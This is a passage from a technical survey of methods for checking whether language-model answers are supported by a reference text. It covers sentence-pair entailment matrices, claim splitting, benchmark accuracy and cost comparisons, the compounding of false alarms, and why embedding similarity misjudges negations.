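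Sometimes no single passage is enough to support a claim. For example, "The clinic opened in 2015. The hospital opened two years later" entails that the hospital opened in 2017, but neither sentence does so alone. The classifier needs both sentences in the same premise, because the claim contains only one fact and can't be split further. Splitting is useful for a claim with two facts, such as "The clinic, which opened in 2015, treats about 300 patients a week", if the reference gives them in separate places.

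Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, measured how much the match between claims and evidence matters. They collected 399 complex Twitter claims about breaking news and split them into 1,169 smaller ones. Annotators gave each smaller claim a verdict and marked the sentences in news articles that justified it. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged whether the original claims were true or false, except those that had remained unverified.

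The table gives its *F1* scores. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where R is recall and P is *precision*, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. Each score is the average of the F1 for true claims and the F1 for false claims.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim, all evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims with human verdicts, all evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims with human verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.627 |
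| Smaller claims without verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.549 |
| Smaller claims with the model's own verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.596 |
| Smaller claims with the model's own verdicts, all evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

Splitting clearly improved results only with matching evidence and human verdicts, neither of which an automatic checker has. With matching evidence but without verdicts, results were slightly worse than with no splitting at all. They were much worse when the model used its own verdicts and unsorted evidence, which is closest to ordinary use.

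The type of error also mattered. A smaller model that often answered "unverified" was less accurate on the smaller claims than Qwen3-14B (0.46 against 0.57), but its verdicts led to almost the same final score (0.584) when the evidence matched. Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining does less damage than a confident mistake. But the smaller model found only 4 percent of the false smaller claims, against 31 percent for Qwen3-14B.

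### SummaC's matrix of sentence pairs

A checker can avoid choosing evidence in advance by running the classifier on every pair of source sentence and answer sentence. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) does this for news summaries. Its example pairs four source sentences with three summary sentences, which gives twelve entailment probabilities.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
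|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest value in each column is the strongest support any source sentence gives that summary sentence. The first two summary sentences have strong support and the third has almost none. SummaC's simpler version averages the three maxima, so the summary scores (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67. Taking the minimum instead gives 0.04. When the same classifier received the whole source and the whole summary together, it gave an entailment probability of 0.91 and missed the unsupported sentence.

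A single low-scoring sentence lowers the mean less in a longer answer. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the mean is 0.89, so a threshold that flags the three-sentence summary may not flag the longer one. The minimum is 0.04 in both cases, but a single classifier error on a faithful sentence can give the whole answer a low score.

Laban and colleagues compared the two rules on six sets of summaries. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones. Guessing gives 50 percent on this measure, while the mean scored 72.1 percent and the minimum 68.8 percent.

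Taking the maximum over the source also has a weakness, because every additional source sentence adds a chance of a false match. Suppose an irrelevant sentence has a 1 percent chance of a wrongly high entailment score. With 33 source sentences, about the average in one of the six test sets, an invented claim has a 1 − 0.99³³ = 28 percent chance of at least one false match, if the errors are independent. SummaC's second version counts how many scores in each column fall into each of 50 equal ranges and learns a weight for each range, so a lone high score need not determine the result. This version reached 74.4 percent.

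Comparing sentence pairs helps some classifiers more than others. With a classifier trained only on MultiNLI, the simpler version scored 56.4 percent on whole texts and 70.3 percent on sentence pairs. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised both scores to 72.1 percent. The pieces of the source also shouldn't be smaller than the pieces of the answer. Comparing single source sentences with a whole summary gave only 58.7 percent with the first classifier, since one sentence rarely supports everything in a summary.

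Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping*, present HaluMap, which adds a correction to the matrix. They noticed that classifiers find contradictions even within a single news article, where there should be almost none. In a report on the Germanwings crash, for example, the classifier scored a psychologist's remark about rage as contradicting many of the other sentences. HaluMap therefore runs the classifier on pairs of sentences from the source, averages the scores for each source sentence, and subtracts that average from the sentence's scores against the answer. A source sentence that scores 0.80 for contradiction with a claim is corrected to 0.10 if its average within the article is 0.70, but only to 0.78 if its average is 0.02.

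On five of SummaC's six test sets, the correction raised HaluMap's balanced accuracy from 74.4 to 75.8 percent. SummaC's simpler version averages 70.7 percent on the same five, but HaluMap also uses a different classifier, so the correction accounts for only part of the difference. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also tried contradiction scores alone. Taking the maximum over the source and again over the answer worked best, at 74.9 percent. Averaging over the answer gave 63.8 percent, because one contradiction is enough to make an answer wrong and averaging dilutes it.

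### When the reference is too long

Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) compared low-compute detectors in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* One was an entailment classifier, which they ran on 2,000 summaries, about half of them with errors that ChatGPT had introduced on request. The classifier first received only the opening 800 characters of each source document, although the median document had 3,458. Its AUROC was 0.567, not much better than guessing. They then varied how much of each document the classifier received.

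| Characters of the source used | Median length in tokens | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 85 | 0.507 |
| 800 | 168 | 0.567 |
| 1,600 | 329 | 0.629 |
| 3,200 | 629 | 0.577 |

Results improved as the text grew to 1,600 characters, then worsened. Faujdar and Kadvani attribute the drop to the classifier's configured limit of 512 tokens. Longer inputs still produce a score and no error message, so a user wouldn't know that the score had become less reliable.

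They also tried a version of SummaC's method, splitting the source into 800-character chunks and the summary into sentences. Taking each sentence's highest entailment score over the chunks and averaging over the sentences raised AUROC to 0.683. Using the minimum instead of the average gave 0.633. A single pass over the 2,000 summaries took about nine minutes on a laptop. Chunking requires about twenty times as many classifier calls, so it would take roughly three hours at the same speed.

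In this version, the classifier now covered the whole document and judged each summary sentence separately. The experiment made both changes at once, so it doesn't separate their effects. Even at 0.683, the detector would rank a faithful summary as riskier than a hallucinated one in nearly a third of random pairs.

### HallDetect

HallDetect combines claim splitting with chunks of several sizes. A small language model extracts at most ten claims from the answer, so any beyond the tenth go unchecked. The program then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 roughly equal groups of sentences, producing up to 31 overlapping chunks. Small chunks isolate a single conflicting sentence, and large ones keep scattered evidence together. Capping the number of chunks at 31 limits computation but makes the chunks longer in long sources, so the smallest chunks in a 160-sentence document would each contain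 ten sentences.

The classifier compares every claim with every chunk, up to 310 pairs for ten claims. The score s_i of claim i is its highest entailment probability across all chunks minus its highest contradiction probability. The two maxima can come from different chunks. If one chunk supports a claim with probability 0.93 and a misleading one contradicts it with probability 0.94, the score is −0.01.

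For n claims with positive scores, the hallucination score of the whole answer is one minus their geometric mean:

H = 1 − (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_n)^(1/n)

If any claim scores zero or less, H is set to 1. HallDetect flags the answer when H is at least 0.5.

If three claims score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their geometric mean is the cube root of 0.081, or 0.433, so H = 0.567 and HallDetect flags the answer. An ordinary average would be 0.633, giving H = 0.367, which is below the threshold. The geometric mean gives more weight to the weak claim, but the high-scoring claims in a longer answer can still dilute it. With nine claims at 0.9 and one at 0.1, H falls to 0.28 and the answer passes.

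The rule for scores of zero or below avoids this dilution. Oukelmoun and colleagues describe it as a penalty for one confidently contradicted claim, but the formula does not require the contradiction to be confident. Suppose a claim has at most 0.05 entailment and 0.10 contradiction in any chunk. The classifier labels it neutral for every chunk, yet its score is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so H becomes 1 and HallDetect flags the whole answer. If the two probabilities were swapped, the score would be +0.05. With nine other claims scoring 0.9 each, H would then be 0.33, and the answer would pass.

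Flagging unsupported additions may well be desirable, but the rule doesn't do it consistently. Readers also can't tell from H alone whether a flagged answer contains a contradiction or an addition, so they have to check the scores and source passages that HallDetect keeps for each claim.

Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect on news summaries (QAGS-CNN/DM), dialogue summaries (TofuEval), summaries with deliberately introduced errors (FalseSum) and answers to biomedical questions (PubMedQA). They compared it with several baselines that need little compute. One runs the same entailment classifier on the whole source and the whole answer. Another, called SelfCheck, has a language model write five alternative summaries and measures how far their embeddings are from the original summary's. The table uses the results with Mistral-7B as the language model.

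| Test set | HallDetect precision | HallDetect recall | HallDetect F1 | SelfCheck F1 | Whole-text classifier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM | 0.627 | 0.970 | 0.762 | 0.731 | 0.638 |
| TofuEval | 0.224 | 0.944 | 0.362 | 0.330 | 0.286 |
| FalseSum | 0.623 | 0.864 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.465 |
| PubMedQA | 0.305 | 0.893 | 0.455 | 0.441 | 0.429 |

HallDetect leads in every row, but often by a small margin. On PubMedQA, a plain cosine comparison of source and answer had an F1 of 0.603, better than this version of HallDetect, although HallDetect reached 0.672 with Llama-3.1-8B. On the news summaries, HallDetect's F1 was between 0.734 and 0.771 with all three language models. When the language models judged the summaries directly, the F1 was 0.589 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.321 with Llama.

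The high recall comes with many false alarms. On TofuEval, more than three of every four flagged summaries were faithful. Lei and colleagues' version of the same news-summary test set contains 122 hallucinated and 113 faithful summaries, so flagging every summary would give an F1 of 0.68. If HallDetect's test had similar proportions, HallDetect's false positive rate was roughly 62 percent with Mistral, and between about 58 and 78 percent across the three language models.

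Compared with the whole-text classifier, splitting and chunking together raised recall on the news summaries from 0.517 to 0.970. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not show how much each contributed. They also did not compare HallDetect with SummaC, the most similar method discussed here.

### How false alarms accumulate

High false positive rates are hard to avoid when one bad claim condemns an answer. A faithful answer passes only if every one of its claims passes. If each claim has a false alarm rate of p and the errors are independent, the chance of flagging a faithful answer with n claims is

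1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of faithful claims, its errors are independent, and one flagged claim is enough to flag an answer, it would flag about 40 percent of faithful answers that contain ten claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

| Claims in the answer | Faithful answers flagged at 5% per claim | Faithful answers flagged at 1% per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
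| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

Keeping the rate for ten-claim answers at 5 percent would require a per-claim rate of about 0.5 percent. Splitting the answer into smaller claims makes the problem worse, because it increases the number of claims without adding information to the answer.

Real errors are not fully independent. One misread pronoun or missing passage can affect several claims. If the errors always occurred together, the rate would stay at 5 percent, because all ten claims would fail in the same answers. When errors are partly shared, the rate is between 5 and 40 percent.

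False alarms also make recall look better than it is. Suppose an answer has one invented claim, which the classifier catches 80 percent of the time, and nine faithful claims with a 5 percent false alarm rate each. The chance of flagging the answer is 1 − 0.20 × 0.95⁹ = 87 percent. In the 7 percent of cases beyond the original 80, the checker misses the invented claim and flags the answer only because of false alarms on faithful claims. These cases count as successes on a benchmark that labels whole answers, as all four used for HallDetect do.

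## How accurate entailment checking is on real model output

In 2019, Falke and colleagues found that standard NLI classifiers transferred poorly to machine-written summaries. Two later projects improved on this with broader training. TRUE (2022) trained a classifier on about 1.7 million examples, and AlignScore (2023) used 4.7 million. But more training data did not reliably improve accuracy. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested both on newer model output, where guessing would score 50 percent. TRUE's classifier scored 61.0 percent and AlignScore 70.4. The simpler version of SummaC, which used a classifier trained on only 371,000 examples, scored 67.9.

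### Training data made for the task

Tang and colleagues thought the kind of data was the problem. A generated sentence often contains several facts, and the evidence for them may be spread over several sentences of the reference. NLI datasets rarely include such cases. Labelling enough real errors by hand would be slow, so they had GPT-4 write artificial examples.

One of their two methods starts from a claim written by a person, such as "The clinic opened in 2015 and treats about 300 patients a week". GPT-3.5 splits it into two facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the opening date, they might be "The clinic opened a year after the library" and "The library opened in 2014". GPT-4 then writes a document containing all four sentences, which supports the claim, and a version without the library's date, which doesn't. A further check by GPT-4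 removes cases where the rest of the text supplies the missing information. The two documents share a topic and most of their content, so a classifier can't tell them apart by word overlap. The shorter version still supports "The clinic treats about 300 patients a week", which gives another training pair.

The other method uses real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence. A program then deletes the source sentences one at a time, and a check after each deletion shows which facts in the summary are no longer supported.

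The two methods produced 14,000 pairs. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 ANLI pairs that earlier classifiers had got wrong, and merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label, "unsupported". MiniCheck therefore gives each claim a single score from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 count as supported. Contradicted and unmentioned claims, such as "It opened in 2005" and "Treatment is free", get the same label. Tang and colleagues justify the merger by noting that contradictions are rare in their benchmark.

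That benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combined ten existing collections of claims that people had checked against documents. The collections include news and dialogue summaries, answers from search engines, and Wikipedia sentences with their citations. Nobody planted errors in the texts. The headline score is the average of the balanced accuracies on the ten collections. The table gives the 2024 results.

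| Checker | Training examples | Balanced accuracy | Cost of checking 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE's classifier | 1,697,000 | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| Flan-T5 trained on ANLI | 163,000 | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 371,000 | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 4,700,000 | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 35,000 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | not applicable | 75.3% | $107 |

The second and fifth rows use the same 770-million-parameter network, so the difference of 13 points comes from the training data.

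Splitting claims into individual facts before checking them did little to improve scores. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, and made checking two to four times as expensive. MiniCheck had already learned to check several facts at once, which may be why splitting did not help it.

### The standing in late 2026

The leaderboard has since added an eleventh collection, RAGTruth, so newer averages are not strictly comparable with those in the table. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* describes a successor with 7 billion parameters that once led the leaderboard at 77.4 percent. By November 2026 the top five models were all *decision models*, used here as classifiers. They select an answer from a fixed list and attach a probability, but write no text. The best, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and averages 79.5 percent.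 A version one-third the size averages 77.8 percent.

These standings come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson also tested a system that their company sells. It checks each part of a claim with two decision models, adds a general-purpose frontier model unless both are confident that the claim is supported, and accepts a contradiction only if two models agree. It scored 79.51 percent on all 29,320 test claims, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 78.47 to 80.53. The ranking of the top five published systems is not very informative because they are only one point apart.

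Large general models do about as well as the specialised ones. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to decide whether a reference supports a claim. Hobbs and Hinson used their frontier model as a judge on a sample of 2,992 claims and compared it with the other checkers.

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 67.8% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
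| Decision model B | 66.6% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model as judge | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| Combined system | 77.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |

The models differ greatly in the kinds of errors they make, which the last column does not show. The decision models miss a third of unsupported claims but raise few false alarms, while the frontier model misses a fifth and raises twice as many false alarms.

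Even a low false alarm rate produces many false flags when most claims are faithful. In RAGTruth, only 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported. Decision model A catches 78.9 percent of them and wrongly flags 7.3 percent of the supported claims, so about 1,000 of its flags are correct and 1,100 are false. The combined system has a higher balanced accuracy (87.8 against 85.8 percent), but about 2,280 of its 3,430 flags are false. A user who had to read every flagged claim might well prefer decision model A despite its lower balanced accuracy.

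Average scores also hide large differences between collections. The leading systems score around 90 percent on REVEAL, which checks steps in chains of reasoning, and around 60 percent on ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions. On AggreFact-CNN, which pairs long news articles with summaries of several sentences, the six best published systems score 64 to 68 percent. Decision model A caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries there. The combined system caught 33, often by reading a summary one sentence at a time and finding a single wrong detail.

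The combined system did worst relative to its rivals on claims that reword their source. It wrongly rejected 35 percent of the supported summaries in AggreFact-XSum, which paraphrase heavily. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found the same bias in five earlier checkers, which also did worse when an output drew on distant parts of the source.

### Errors in the human labels

Wrong labels and ambiguous examples account for some of the missing 20 points. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and had four language models check each one. Where a model disagreed with the human label and its reasoning looked sound to three LLM judges, members of the team examined the case. Of these 344 cases, 117 had a wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and 68 had a label that was clearly right.

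One ambiguous case depended on whether the reader knew that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Corrections and removals cut the number of unsupported AggreFact-CNN examples from 47 to 21. Low scores on that collection may therefore be due in large part to its labels.

Cleaning the data changed the ranking. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine checkers, although its F1 (averaged over both labels) rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. The search for wrong labels could find only those that conflicted with at least one language model's output, which may have favoured language models somewhat. However, people confirmed every correction, and the ranking excluded the four models used in the search. Seo and colleagues also found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of 12 language models, and that o1 with such a prompt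 performed best overall.

### Making a language model reason in steps

Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, changed the prompt in another way. Their instructions make a language model work through entailment in three steps:

1. Split the claim into smaller claims.
2. For each one, look for a passage in the source that supports or refutes it, and label it as entailed, contradicted or neutral.
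3. Accept the whole claim only if every part is entailed.

Given the claim "The clinic opened in 2015 and charges nothing", the model should quote the opening date for the first part, find nothing about charges for the second, and reject the claim. CLATTER has one model do all these steps in one response, whereas HallDetect uses separate programs for them.

Eliav and colleagues compared this with simply asking the model whether the claim was consistent with the source. They used human-labelled claims from three of LLM-AggreFact's collections: ClaimVerify (search engine answers), LFQA (long answers to questions) and TofuEval (dialogue summaries). Four reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, gained 3.76 percentage points on average. QwQ-32B-Preview had the largest average gain, 5.72 points. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 73.2 to 80.2 percent on ClaimVerify, but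 Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.8 points on LFQA. Four ordinary language models gained about half as much, and all four got worse on TofuEval.

The team added the instructions one at a time to find out which one helped, and averaged the results over all eight models, using 100 examples from each collection.

| Instructions | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 71.0% | 82.6% | 68.8% |
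| Split the claim | 71.1% | 80.5% | 68.3% |
| Also separate neutral from contradicted | 73.1% | 79.5% | 72.3% |
| Also find the evidence | 74.5% | 83.1% | 71.6% |

Splitting alone slightly lowered the average, as Tang and colleagues would have predicted. The gain came from the other two instructions. Two authors also read the reasoning of two models on 40 claims. The models identified the right evidence, or correctly found none, for about 70 percent of the smaller claims with the plain request and 97 to 98 percent with CLATTER.

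The paper also reports that MiniCheck scored only 55.6 percent on LFQA, although Tang and colleagues measured 85.2 percent for their own version on the same collection. The versions, samples and metrics may differ, but a 30-point gap is hard to explain that way. I trust the comparison between prompts, where only the prompt changes, more than the comparison with MiniCheck.

### A fine-tuned classifier against prompting

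LLM-AggreFact has only two labels, but the 2025 SciHal shared task, a public competition on answers to scientific questions, used three: entailment, contradiction and unverifiable. In *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) started with a DeBERTa-v3-large classifier already trained on five NLI datasets and trained it further on the competition's examples. Their entry had the highest weighted F1 on the public leaderboard. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the three labels in proportion to how common each label is.

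The classifier also outperformed the team's prompted large language models and a more elaborate system that fed embeddings and NLI probabilities into a second classifier. This is good evidence for fine-tuning when labelled examples from the same task are available. Without them, a user would have to rely on a general classifier or a prompt.

### Clinical-trial summaries

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) shows that an untuned classifier can perform badly in a specialised field. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. A small DeBERTa classifier compared each summary sentence with the trial record, and Williams averaged the entailment probabilities over each summary. One annotator rated 51 outputs from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness.

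The mean entailment probability had a Spearman correlation of 0.304 with the overall human ratings, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical rankings). The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.53, because there were so few outputs. The correlation with the rating of unsupported claims, the most common fault, was −0.058, which is indistinguishable from zero.

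An invented but plausible sentence is neutral, like "Treatment is free", so a high entailment score would be the classifier's mistake. Williams explains that such a sentence can get a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record, but this confuses entailment with the absence of contradiction.

Other explanations seem at least as likely. Average entailment was only 0.16 to 0.25 for the three models, so the classifier may have failed to recognise support for many faithful sentences. Averaging also hides a single invented sentence among sound ones. Most outputs were rated poorly for unsupported claims, with a mean of 1.55, so there was little variation for any score to track. The study is a reason to test a classifier on local material before relying on it, but it can't show that entailment is the wrong thing to measure.

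Entailment checking was also weak on unsupported content in an earlier study with more direct labels. *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation* (Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2024) checked generated biographies against Wikipedia, and native speakers labelled the English and Chinese ones. NLI scores worked well on whole sentences but poorly on single facts. They beat detectors trained on hallucinations when Wikipedia confirmed or refuted a statement, but not when it did neither.

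### When the reference is silent

Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach in *FACTOID*. They argue that a missing entailment need not indicate a hallucination, because the reference may contain too little information or cover a different aspect of the topic. In their main example, a model writes that President Barack Obama ruled out sending troops to Ukraine, while the retrieved document quotes Joe Biden ruling it out. A standard classifier labels this pair "neutral", but they want it to label the pair "refuted" and mark the wrong name.

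The objection is correct about factuality, since "Treatment is free" may be true of the clinic, but the sentence is still unfaithful because the reference doesn't support it. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, explicitly count a claim as unsupported if it is true in the world but not entailed by the document. They add that a system answering from retrieved documents needs this rule. "Neutral" is a defensible verdict on the Obama sentence too, since a report of what Biden said doesn't settle what Obama said. Calling the sentence false requires knowing who was president at the time.

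Rawte and colleagues report 40 percent better accuracy than standard entailment methods, but on artificial data. They replaced names, places and dates in sentences, changed numbers by up to 20 percent, and had GPT-4 paraphrase the altered sentences. A detector trained on such replacements should be good at finding them, so its score is weaker evidence of how well it detects the errors that models make unprompted.

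Reporting "unsupported" separately from "contradicted" tells readers when to look for a better source, but the two are hard to tell apart. For *LLMpedia* (2026), a human expert reviewed 99 verdicts by an LLM judge, 33 each of supported, refuted and lacking evidence. The expert labeled 37 of the claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 lacking evidence. The expert and the LLM often disagreed about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it.

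### Choosing between a classifier and an LLM judge

Do Rosario and Atef gave the same 495 human-labelled claims from LLM-AggreFact to Jev, one of the leading decision models, and to GPT-6 Astra, which had to answer with a single label.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over 11 collections | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

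The sample has only 45 claims from each collection, so the accuracy figures are rough, and the difference between them could plausibly be anywhere from 5.6 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's. The difference in accepted claims is much more certain. GPT-6 Astra's strictness also led it to reject more supported claims. The published counts imply that it rejected about 27 percent of them, against 18 percent for Jev.

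The classifier is much cheaper to run, here by a factor of 187. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, checking an answer with GPT-4 could easily cost ten times as much as writing it, because a long answer needs many checks. Letting GPT-6 Astra reason for longer raised its cost to $10.70 but improved its accuracy by only 0.3 points. Do Rosario and Atef also sent GPT-6 Astra only the claims that Jev classified with low confidence. This matched the larger model's accuracy for $2.92, but so did sending the same share of claims at random.

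Jev's probability is more useful for setting a threshold. On the 35 percent of claims where Jev was most confident, it accepted only 2.1 percent of the unsupported ones. The other 65 percent of claims need another check. OpenAI's interface returns no probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, so its users can't adjust a threshold to balance misses against false alarms.

Stability depends partly on who runs the model. A classifier with downloadable weights stays the same until whoever runs it changes it, while a company can alter or withdraw a hosted decision model or judge. An earlier run of Jev on the same 495 claims scored 72.4 percent, and the gap between Jev's two runs was larger than the gap between Jev and GPT-6 Astra.

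How well LLM judges agree with human annotators also depends on the model. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90.2 percent of claims and GPT-5.2 on 82.4 percent. The gap was largely because GPT-5.2 was stricter about overstatement. With a second annotator and different claims, the figures were 95.0 and 94.1 percent. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) tested two LLM judges on 100 biomedical outputs, many of them difficult. One judge had very low agreement with both human raters on the verdicts, but agreed with them better on usefulness and safety.

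The judge is better on *explainability* if it writes out its reasons. MiniCheck returns a score without showing which word or passage caused it. Splitting the claim narrows the fault to one fact, and a matrix like SummaC's shows which source sentence scored highest. A judge that follows CLATTER's steps can quote its evidence for each part of the claim, and a reader can check those quotations against the source. However, the quotations take many more tokens, and the $8.93 price for GPT-6 Astra covered only single-label answers without explanations.

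## Why similar direction does not mean agreement

Comparing embeddings costs even less than running a small classifier, and developers use it to check answers. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, propose it for banks, which need checks that they can explain to regulators. Their *groundedness score* splits the answer and the reference into sentences. Each answer sentence a_i gets its highest cosine with any reference sentence c_j:

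S(a_i) = max_j cos(a_i, c_j)

The score for the whole answer is the average of its sentences' highest cosines. This is SummaC's calculation with cosines in place of entailment probabilities. Sudjianto and colleagues take a high average to mean the answer is "less likely to contain hallucinations", and they first suspect the sentence whose highest cosine is lowest. They also offer an NLI score as an alternative.

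In an invented example, an encoder compares three generated sentences with a reference about a clinic that opened in 2015. The true sentence "It has been open since 2015" gets a cosine of 0.80, the false sentence "It opened in 2005" gets 0.90, and the unsupported sentence "Treatment is free" gets 0.45. The lowest score correctly identifies the unsupported sentence. But the false sentence scores higher than the true one, so any threshold that accepts the true sentence also accepts the false one. Sudjianto and colleagues convert scores into probabilities with a curve fitted to human judgements. A rising curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't correct this error.

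Common software includes similar checks. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) lists several, including an evaluator in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models. By default, the evaluator accepts an answer as correct if its cosine with the known correct answer is at least 0.8.

### What contrastive training rewards

Many sentence encoders learn by *contrastive training*. The training data consist of positive pairs, which are texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases. For each positive pair (x, y), the procedure also draws M other texts at random, called negatives. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analyse the usual penalty, or loss, for one pair:

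L = −ln [ exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σ_i exp(f(x_i)·f(y)/τ) ) ]

Here f(x) is the embedding of x, scaled to length one so that each dot product is a cosine, and x_1 to x_M are the negatives. The temperature τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss.

If τ = 0.1, the positive pair has a cosine of 0.3, and two negatives have cosines of 0.1 and −0.1 to y, the three exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 0.4, and the loss is −ln(20.1/23.2) = 0.14. Raising the positive pair's cosine to 0.8 cuts the loss to 0.001. Training lowers the loss by pulling positive pairs together and pushing negatives away.

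Wang and Isola measure these two effects separately. *Alignment* is the average distance between the members of a positive pair, and *uniformity* describes how evenly the embeddings of all texts spread over the sphere of unit vectors:

L_align = E ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α, for positive pairs (x, y)

L_uniform = ln E exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²), for independent random texts x and y

E is the average, α and t are positive constants, and lower values are better in both cases. For unit vectors, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v). With α = 2, a positive pair with a cosine of 0.8 adds 0.4 to the alignment loss, and a pair with identical embeddings adds nothing.

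Wang and Isola prove that, as the number of negatives M grows, the contrastive loss minus ln M approaches the sum of two terms. The first is lowest exactly when the two texts in every positive pair have the same embedding. The second is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, if any encoder can achieve that. With a finite dataset, no encoder can do both perfectly, so training produces a compromise between them.

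The loss has no term for truth or entailment. A random negative for "The clinic opened in 2015" is likely to be about something else, such as a football match, so the encoder can separate the two by topic and vocabulary alone. If "The clinic opened in 2005" were a third negative in the example above, with a cosine of 0.9, the loss would rise from 0.001 to 1.31 and training would push the embeddings of the two sentences apart. But random draws almost never produce such a near-copy. Developers can deliberately add contradictions from NLI datasets as negatives, which *SPARSECL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes as the usual choice when training on such data. How much this helps with wrong dates depends on how many near-copies the dataset contains.

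The standard tests of encoders also reward shared topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, describes the scale that human raters use in semantic similarity benchmarks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two texts on different topics get 0, two that share only a topic get 0.2, and two that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information get 0.6. Cao points out that the scale is mostly about topic and does not account for negation.

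### Negations that outscore paraphrases

Cao's main example uses the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters gave it a similarity of 0.96 with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". With the encoder gte-base-en-v1.5, the headline and its paraphrase have a cosine of 0.82, an angle of 34.9 degrees. The headline and its negation have a cosine of 0.94, an angle of 19.9 degrees. Cao tried nine encoders on this example. With eight of them, the negation was closer to the headline than the paraphrase was. With the ninth, both had a cosine of 0.95.

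To see how common this is, Cao took sentence pairs from a similarity benchmark, used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether that first sentence was closer to its negation or to the second sentence. The table gives averages over the encoders.

| Human similarity rating of the original pair | Cases in which the negation was closer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (nearly unrelated) | 99% |
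| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly similar) | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly equivalent) | 23% |

The 99 percent figure is the least troubling, because "The clinic did not open in 2015" arguably should be closer to "The clinic opened in 2015" than a sentence about football is. Search engines depend on this. The last row matters more for checking answers, because a faithful answer often paraphrases its reference. Even the best encoder, mxbai-embed-large-v1, scored the negation as more similar to the original than a close paraphrase in about 16 percent of Cao's test cases.

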